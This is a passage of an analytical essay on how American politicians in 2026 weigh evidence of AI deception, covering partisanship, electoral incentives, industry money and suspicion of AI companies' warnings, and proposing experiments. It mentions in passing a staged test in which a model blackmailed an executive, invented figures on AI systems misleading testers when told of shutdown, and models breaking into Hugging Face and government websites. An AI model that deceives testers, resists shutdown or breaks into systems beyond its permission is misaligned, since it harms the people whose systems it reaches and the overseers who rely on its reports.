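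More than a dozen Republicans openly contradicted Trump. This is evidence against simple obedience, but he may still have kept other Republicans quiet, and those who spoke may have been following Hawley, Thune or the AI companies. Neither party had a settled position on AI. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) describes lawmakers as divided on the subject even within their own parties.

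The third explanation is electoral. Senator Kevin Cramer described Trump's stance as "the least popular position in America", which suggests that he had considered its popularity. Democrats also saw an opportunity. Joe Morelle said that Republicans should be ashamed of doing nothing, and many of his colleagues spoke of dealing with AI after winning a majority.

The electoral calendar offers little support for this explanation. In Raw Story's summary, four Republican senators spoke up for taking the risks seriously or regulating AI (Tillis, Kennedy, Cramer and Hawley). None of them was standing for re-election in 2026, so perhaps they risked less by annoying the president. But Cruz, Scott and Budd, who dismissed the warnings, weren't standing either. About two thirds of senators don't face voters at any given election, so even if elections had no connection with opinions, the chance that none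 of four would be standing is (2/3)⁴, or about 20 per cent.

Polls make the electoral explanation plausible for both parties. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey found that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In a Gallup survey the same year, 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Neither survey covered deception or self-preservation, and voters who worry about AI may not base their vote on it. Still, a politician of either party who wanted to please voters would have had little reason to dismiss the subject.

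Those figures come from a year before Trump's statement. Earlier research suggests that they might have changed after it, because many Republican voters move towards whatever position they hear he holds. To measure his influence, pollsters would need to ask the same question shortly before and after 14 September. If Republican concern fell while Democratic concern held steady, his post would be the likely cause. If Democratic concern rose as Republican concern fell, some Democrats were probably reacting against him. If concern in both parties moved in the same direction, a new incident or more news coverage would be a better explanation.

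Such a shift would also change Republican politicians' incentives. A member who contradicted Trump in September because voters were worried might say something different by the spring without having learned anything new about AI.

It is impossible to tell from public statements alone which of the three explanations applies, since a politician could say the same thing under any of them. Suppose that half of a party's members sincerely doubt a finding and say so 80 per cent of the time, while the other half believe it but express doubt 40 per cent of the time to please their leader. One third of the members who express doubt would then actually believe the finding, and a reporter would have no way of knowing which ones.

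Private statements would be more informative. The one Democrat who called Coxon wrong in Solender's account did so anonymously, which suggests that Democrats may have felt some pressure to sound worried, just as Republicans may have felt some to sound calm. Bernie Sanders also arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties for 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that the planned speakers included the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face incident. An anonymous survey of the senators' beliefs before and after the briefing would have been more informative than further interviews in the corridor.

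### Experiments and surveys on officials and AI

For their 2023 paper *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Daniel Schiff worked with a think tank that emailed more than 7,300 American state legislators about AI policy. Some emails contained expert information, others told a story, and a comparison group received a plain introduction to the think tank. Legislators were more likely to engage with emails that contained a story or expert information, and both increased engagement by about the same amount.

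Vivid stories can compete with expert analysis for legislators' attention, which may help explain why the blackmail scenario became so well known. But clicking on a link doesn't show whether a legislator understood or believed the material, and the experiment didn't test how legislators interpret findings of AI deception.

Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed American local officials through the polling organisation CivicPulse in 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT made AI familiar to the public. Democrats supported regulation more strongly and consistently, but Republicans had moved towards majority support by 2023. Many officials in both parties felt badly informed about AI. The parties' prior attitudes were therefore closer than on gun control, and more officials were open to persuasion. The surveys don't show whether Republicans moved because of evidence, news coverage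 or something else.

### A test with neutral labels

An experiment could separate the three explanations by adapting the Danish design. Researchers would first ask state legislators how strictly governments should regulate AI, preferably a week or more in advance so that the question wasn't fresh in their minds. They would then show each legislator a small table of invented results, saying clearly that the figures were invented. For example:

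| | Reported honestly to the tester | Misled the tester |
|---|---|---|
| AI system told that it would be shut down | 225 | 75 |
| AI system not told | 102 | 18 |

Systems facing shutdown misled the tester in 25 per cent of runs, compared with 15 per cent for the others, although the largest number in the table gives the impression that they are more honest. A second version would swap the column headings, making deception less common under threat of shutdown (75 per cent against 85). Supporters of strict regulation would presumably prefer the first result and opponents the second.

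The placebo group would see the same counts in a table about an ordinary computer program, with rows labelled "setting 1" and "setting 2" and columns labelled "finished the task" and "did not finish". If legislators who saw the AI labels misread unwelcome results more often than the placebo group misread the same counts, that would suggest motivated reasoning, once the researchers had accounted for what legislators expected the results to be.

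The researchers could test a leader's influence by randomly assigning a third of legislators to read Trump's statement of 14 September before seeing the table, a third to read Tillis's reply, and a third to read an unrelated text. Both statements are real, so the researchers would not be deceiving participants. If Republicans follow Trump, those who read his statement should be less willing to accept that AI systems deceive people than those who read Tillis's reply. Democrats might show the opposite pattern.

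Testing for electoral calculation requires comparing what legislators believe with what they tell voters. Each legislator could first report anonymously what the table showed, then draft two sentences about it for constituents. Someone who read the table correctly but told constituents the opposite would have deliberately misreported it. Only half the legislators should know in advance that they would have to write these sentences. If that half read the table less accurately, the cause would probably be the prospect of defending a position in public, which also made Danish councillors more biased.

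A table with one right answer would leave out most of the dispute, which is about how much weight to give a staged test. In a second task, all the legislators could read how researchers had set up a blackmail scenario. Some would rate the method from 0 to 10 before learning the result, and the others would rate it after reading either that the model usually blackmailed the executive or that it almost never did. If the two camps gave similar ratings before learning the result, but each gave lower ratings after reading an unwelcome one, then their objection to staging would be partly due to the result. Some of that change could still be reasonable, because a surprising result can be a sign of a bad method.

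The main obstacle is the small number of politicians. Testing for bias in reading the tables means comparing the gap in correct answers between welcome and unwelcome results under AI labels with the same gap in the placebo group, which requires four groups. A sample of 1,000 legislators, about one in seven of all American state legislators, would put 250 in each group. If about 65 per cent answered correctly, the margin of error for the difference between the gaps would be about 12 points. The test could then detect a bias of roughly 30 points, as found for Danish schools, but not one of 9 points, as found among American partisans. The comparison between Trump's statement and Tillis's would be even less precise because it would use only two thirds of the Republicans.

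## Industry ties and distrust of industry

Officials also have loyalties outside their party. Suppose a company that runs private schools paid for part of a councillor's election campaign, and he later interprets a report with mixed findings on private schools as favourable to them. There are at least three possible explanations, one of which is that the money affected his judgment.

The company may have supported him because he already liked private schools, which is selection. Or its staff may visit him every month with studies that favour private schools, so that he judges fairly what he reads but never hears about the rest. That is exposure. The remaining possibility is biased judgment, in which he would have read the very same report differently without the tie. Only biased judgment is motivated reasoning. (He might also do his donor a favour without believing a word of the company's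 case, but then his reasoning isn't the problem.)

| Explanation | Was he friendly before the tie? | Would he still differ from a colleague without the tie after both had seen the same evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Yes | Probably, because they started with different attitudes |
| Exposure | Not necessarily | Probably not |
| Biased judgment | Not necessarily | Yes |

To show that an industry tie biased an official's judgment, researchers would need to know what the official thought before the tie and what the official thinks after reading the same evidence as a colleague. Two American studies, one on oil money and one on congressional staff, each provide part of this information.

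### Oil money follows votes

Goldberg, Marlon and colleagues (2020), in *Oil and gas companies invest in legislators that vote against the environment*, tested whether oil and gas companies' donations to members of Congress come before or after votes that favor the companies. They measured votes using the scores that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, gives members. For 14 pairs of consecutive elections between 1990 and 2018, they tested whether a member's score in one election cycle predicted donations in the next, and whether donations predicted later scores.

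In 13 of the 14 pairs, members who had voted against environmental policies more often received significantly more money in the next cycle. On average, an environmental voting score 10 points lower predicted an extra $1,700. Donations significantly predicted later votes in only two pairs. In the stronger of these, $10,000 in donations in 2004 was associated with about one percentage point more votes against environmental policies in 2006. The average association across all the pairs was about a tenth as large.

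Based on these averages, a member who scores 80 points lower than a colleague can expect about $13,600 more in the next cycle. That money would shift the member's voting by little more than a tenth of a percentage point.

This is good evidence for selection but weaker evidence that money has no influence, partly because a member who already votes against nearly every environmental bill can't vote against many more. The analysis also leaves out members who served only one term, and it can't measure any effect donations have on who wins a seat. Members who know that oil companies reward certain votes may also vote with the next donation in mind, in which case the influence would come before the money. Nor does a vote show what a member believes about the climate.

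### What congressional staff hear

Members of Congress get much of their information through their staff. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) reports an August 2016 survey of chiefs of staff and legislative directors, the aides who turn letters, lobbying and research into advice on how to vote. The survey received answers from 101 aides in 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6 per cent. The sample was more Democratic than senior staff as a whole (54 per cent against 43 per cent) but otherwise looked similar.

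The aides guessed what share of people in their district or state supported each of five policies, and the researchers compared the guesses with estimates from large public surveys. Most guesses were poor. Support for background checks on gun sales ranged from 73 to 95 per cent across districts, yet 91 per cent of aides guessed too low. Similarly, 78 per cent underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing President Obama's health law, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it. More experienced aides were no more accurate, and a close election generally didn't improve accuracy either.

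Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups, compared with unions and other mass-membership groups, made larger errors. So did aides whose bosses received a larger share of their donations from the industries concerned. A natural explanation is that someone who hears mostly from employers may come to think the whole district agrees with them.

Aides who already share the opinions of business may choose to rely on business groups, which could produce the same pattern. Aides also tended to assume that constituents agreed with them. Depending on the issue, aides who supported a policy and aides who opposed it differed by 17 to 36 percentage points in their guesses about constituents' support. The researchers put the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Rifle Association in the same category, so they couldn't separate ties to business from conservative politics. They describe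 these correlations as "at best suggestive".

They therefore ran two experiments in the same survey. In one, aides imagined that their office had received letters about a bill. Each aide read that the writers were either employees of a large local company, constituents, or members of a non-profit citizens' group. When the writers were company employees, 62 per cent of aides thought the letters were very or somewhat representative of constituents' opinions, compared with 34 per cent for ordinary constituents and 29 per cent for the citizens' group.

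Giving more weight to letters from one company's employees than to letters from ordinary residents looks like a mistake, since the employees are hardly a better cross-section of the district. However, each group contained only between 17 and 36 aides, and the researchers hadn't registered their hypotheses in advance. The experiment suggests that congressional staff in general give business a good deal of credit. It didn't test whether ties to business change an aide's judgment, because it varied only who wrote the letters.

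The other experiment concerned campaign donors. Few aides would admit that a donor had changed their mind, so the researchers used a list experiment, which hides each person's answer. Aides read a list of people, such as a business representative or a colleague from the other party, and said only how many had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. Half the aides saw four items, and the rest saw the same four plus "a group that provided campaign contributions to my Member". The average count was 2.84 with the short list and 3.30 with the long one, which implies that about 45 per cent of aides had gained a new perspective after speaking with a donor.

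The margin of error is about 53 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to nearly everybody. Even if 45 per cent is right, an aide may gain a new perspective by learning something true. The donation may have mattered only because it got the donor a meeting, and an earlier field experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found that donations make meetings with senior staff more likely. In that case, donations expose aides to new information, which could change their views without any biased reasoning.

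Exposure can itself reflect motivated reasoning, however. Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, a team that included the same three authors, later found in *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* that congressional offices ask stakeholders for their opinions as well as receiving unsolicited ones. An office that calls the people it expects to agree with it is doing something close to the one-sided memory search that Kunda described.

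The oil study is therefore mainly evidence of selection, and the staff study is mainly evidence of exposure, probably with some selection. Neither shows that an industry tie makes officials judge the same facts differently. The staff study also measured beliefs about public opinion, and an aide who misjudges voters' opinions may still interpret a scientific report correctly.

### When the industry gives the warning

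Oil and gas companies opposed limits on emissions, so officials who trusted the industry had a reason to doubt climate warnings, and officials who distrusted it had a reason to believe them. With AI, many of the warnings come from the companies that new rules would restrict. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes AI companies sending Washington competing plans for superintelligence while OpenAI and Anthropic were disclosing break-ins by their own models. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that by December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked, on the same day, for strict limits.

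As a result, an official can get from either attitude to either conclusion.

| Attitude to AI companies | A reason to accept a finding of AI deception | A reason to dismiss it |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | The companies know their own products best | Rules based on it would hold back a valuable industry |
| Hostile | It shows how reckless the companies are | It is a sales pitch, or a way to shut out rivals |

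Whether a senator likes AI companies is therefore a poor guide to how she will react to the next finding. People can also easily allege motivated reasoning, but it is hard to test for, because an observer can explain any reaction afterwards by picking the attitude that fits.

Companies in the AI industry disagree about policy, so a politician who wants to side with industry has to decide which company to support. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, report that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, along with Democrats and safety groups, worried that the talks could leave companies to police themselves. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, have also spent the year on opposite sides over China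 and open-source AI.

### A money grab, or regulatory capture

The Republican senators who spoke to Raw Story in September described different ways the companies might profit. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, saw "rent-seeking by giant companies", meaning an attempt to make money through favourable rules instead of better products. He thought they wanted government to lock in their dominance and stop new competitors. Rick Scott said that businesses had often asked him for regulation when he was governor of Florida, and that they meant "I don't want any competition". Ted Budd wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products that they would later sell.

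Budd also said that the companies should focus their engineering on safety. He doubted their motives and opposed slowing down, but he evidently thought there was something to fix.

David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump and former White House AI czar, has made the case most persistently. In March 2026 he said that AI executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public" (Axios, *AI CEOs are scaring America*, 2026). In September he told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026). When Amodei published a more detailed plan for regulation at the end of November, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", the term for an industry gaining control of the rules meant to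 restrain it.

Sacks held much the same view before and after the summer's break-ins. That isn't necessarily a refusal to learn, because his charge is about why companies ask for regulation, and a break-in is poor evidence about that. He also doesn't seem to think AI products are harmless, since he favors product liability, which only matters if products can do damage. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he wants liability to discipline the companies instead of having government approve models.

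Suspicion of the companies' motives isn't confined to one party. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026), published in the left-leaning *American Prospect*, argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were spending investors' money so fast that finances, not safety, could be the real reason for wanting a slowdown. *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* (Hallas, 2026) reported another theory, that the companies wanted to push aside American rivals that favour open-source models. When the three companies repeated their plea in December, Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested they just wanted to protect their market position.

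These theories don't fit together well. A company that wants to sell more security products gains from a fast and frightening race, while one that is running out of money gains from a pause. Different companies may have different motives, but an official who accepts every theory without noticing the conflicts had probably already decided to reject the warnings.

### Complaints from both parties

By October, politicians in both parties were annoyed with AI executives. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) quotes three politicians whose complaints sound alike but have different implications for the evidence.

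Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said that the companies were "tripping over their own shoelaces" in trying to explain the value of AI to the public. That is a criticism of their salesmanship, which someone could make whether or not they believed the research findings. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat in the House, said "You cannot trust billionaires to make decisions to keep us safe". His distrust is a reason to doubt the companies' reassurances and to regulate them. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, expressed distrust of the warnings when he complained in a letter to Amodei about "panic-inducing commentary".

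Khanna and Moreno could both be right about the companies. Each could also be choosing which half of the companies' message to doubt based on what he already wanted to do about regulation. A fair-minded sceptic would apply the same standard to both halves. A reporter could check whether the two men do so by asking each whether he believes a company statement that he would like to be true.

Trump administration officials complained that Anthropic had withheld information about safety incidents in which its models had affected government websites. Amodei didn't mention the incidents at a meeting with Trump in late September. The company told officials about them on 8 October and published an account the following evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the agencies once its reviews were complete.

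Some in Washington accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger, and others accused it of concealing incidents. A company might well do both, by talking freely about distant catastrophes but being slow to disclose embarrassing failures. If Anthropic exaggerates, an official should worry less about its predictions, but if it conceals incidents, she should worry more, because there may be more of them than she has heard about. An official who uses both charges to dismiss everything Anthropic publishes is wrongly treating concealment as a reason to worry less.

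### When discounting is sound

Officials are right to care about who pays for a warning. By Bayes' rule, a warning is weaker evidence of danger the more likely the company would be to give it even if there were none.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the next AI systems will be seriously dangerous. The table uses invented percentages to compare a company that profits from warnings with one that loses money from them.

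| | Warnings pay | Warnings cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the company warns if the danger is real | 90 | 50 |
| Chance the company warns if it isn't | 60 | 10 |
| Official's belief in the danger after a warning | 27 | 56 |
| Official's belief in the danger after silence | 6 | 12 |

The costly warning raises the official's estimate far more, even though a company in that position would often keep quiet about a real danger. The profitable warning raises it only slightly, so Cruz and Scott have a point if they are right about the profits. But that warning would be worthless only if the company were equally likely to issue it whether or not the danger was real. A suspicious motive is a reason for the official to stay close to her original 20 per cent, but it doesn't justify dropping to zero.

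It is hard to say whether AI companies' warnings help or hurt them. The warnings have probably made the companies less popular. Curi reports that Anthropic and OpenAI face a developing investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, and that a recent poll found most Americans think AI is bad for society. Admitting that a model broke into someone else's computers also invites lawsuits. But the companies could also profit in the ways the senators listed. Anthropic gave its critics more material in October with a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws, a step it had broadly opposed before. It later walked back parts of the bill.

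Scott also said that people with families shouldn't be building something that is going to kill their families. Sacks made the related point that the companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). In effect, he was asking them to back their warning by giving something up.

A company that slows down alone may only hand the lead to a less careful rival. VandeHei and Allen read the companies' plea this way, as a sign that they trust neither themselves nor each other in an unregulated race. If so, a sincere company would ask for rules that bind everyone, but so would a company that wanted to shut out competitors, so we can't judge sincerity from the request alone. A rule that falls hardest on the company proposing it is better evidence of sincerity than one that mostly burdens newcomers or open-source developers.

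Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei pointed out that Anthropic has already voluntarily adopted some of the rules he proposed. One of his proposals is a legal "speed limit" on AI systems building their successors, and Parekh reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version internally.

The 14-day delay is some evidence of sincerity, but how strong depends on what it cost the company. Suppose favourable rules would be worth a billion dollars to a company, and showing restraint makes those rules 10 percentage points more likely. A completely cynical company would then pay up to 100 million dollars to show restraint. If the delay costs less than that, a cynical company would delay too, and we can't use the delay to tell it from a sincere one. The real figures would be hard to work out, so a politician who says that the delay is meaningless,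 or that it proves good faith, is mostly guessing.

Employees who speak out against their employer's wishes are usually more persuasive because they risk their jobs. In November, Axios reported alarm about safety inside the leading companies, and *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) describes top Democrats demanding restrictions in response. Sacks's suggestion that somebody arranged Coxon's resignation to help Anthropic matters for the same reason. If it is true, the warning that came with the resignation deserves no more weight than a company press release. But anyone can say that about any resignation, so the suggestion needs evidence.

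The source also matters more for some claims than for others. A prediction that AI could kill everyone by 2030 depends heavily on the judgment of the person making it. Outsiders with access to the models can repeat a laboratory test such as the blackmail scenario, though they may disagree about what it means. Officials can ask the victim of a break-in, in this case Hugging Face, whether it happened. An official who suspects Anthropic of a money grab has a fair reason to discount its forecasts, a weaker reason to discount its experiments, and hardly any reason to doubt that the break-ins took place.

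Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are rivals, but if all three would gain from rules that keep newcomers out, their warnings aren't independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. The same warning from a company that expected the rules to hurt it would be much stronger evidence.

Outside evaluators are the best answer to the money-grab charge. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that has no models to sell or market position to protect. Some of its researchers wrote the paper comparing research on AI scheming with the ape-language experiments, so they evidently don't believe every alarming result. If the institute finds that a model misleads its testers, Cruz's theory about market dominance doesn't explain the finding. METR, the non-profit whose president told senators about the Hugging Face break-in, is in a similar position.

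Evaluators have interests too. They often need the companies' cooperation to test unreleased models, and an institute that studies a danger may get more funding if the danger looks serious. These interests seem weaker than a company's interest in its own sales. A bigger practical problem is that evaluators' independence helps only if officials believe in it. In the experiment with think tanks and newspapers, advice from a sender on the other side of politics had no detectable effect. An American conservative may not see a British government institute as neutral.

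### Campaign money in 2026

Groups on both sides of the argument over AI rules spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter describes super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections) aligned with Anthropic and OpenAI putting millions of dollars into competing candidates. Public First Action, an AI safety group, announced a $15 million project to support Republicans, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. The project began with more than $7 million of advertising and featured Representative Byron Donalds and Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody.

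Goldberg and colleagues put the oil and gas industry's contributions to all congressional candidates in 2018 at 84 million dollars. Public First Action was planning to spend almost a fifth of that amount on four politicians.

The four had already backed guardrails for AI, which suggests that the funders chose politicians who agreed with them, as with the oil companies. Hawley wasn't standing for re-election in 2026, so the advertising for him looks more like a reward, or an example to other Republicans, than an attempt to save his seat. The money may still make it harder for any of them to change position later.

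Industry money can give a candidate a reason to accept warnings about AI risk as well as a reason to doubt them, so it isn't always distinct from safety money. If one group of super PACs is aligned with Anthropic, an AI company, a candidate it supports has an industry tie that can make those warnings more welcome.

Spending figures can't show whether the people who receive this money judge AI findings differently because of it. Researchers would need to know how recipients assessed a finding such as the Hugging Face break-in before the support began, then compare any later change with that of similar colleagues who received nothing. They would also have to check that both groups had seen the same briefings, since different briefings could explain a difference in judgment. A survey could go further by describing an incident that a company, one of its rivals and a government institute had all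 reported on, and telling each legislator about only one of the reports. If politicians with support from an Anthropic-aligned group trusted Anthropic's report more than their colleagues did, but rated the institute's report about the same, the tie would be a plausible cause. Even then, the groups chose whom to support, and a project that backs four politicians gives researchers only four cases.
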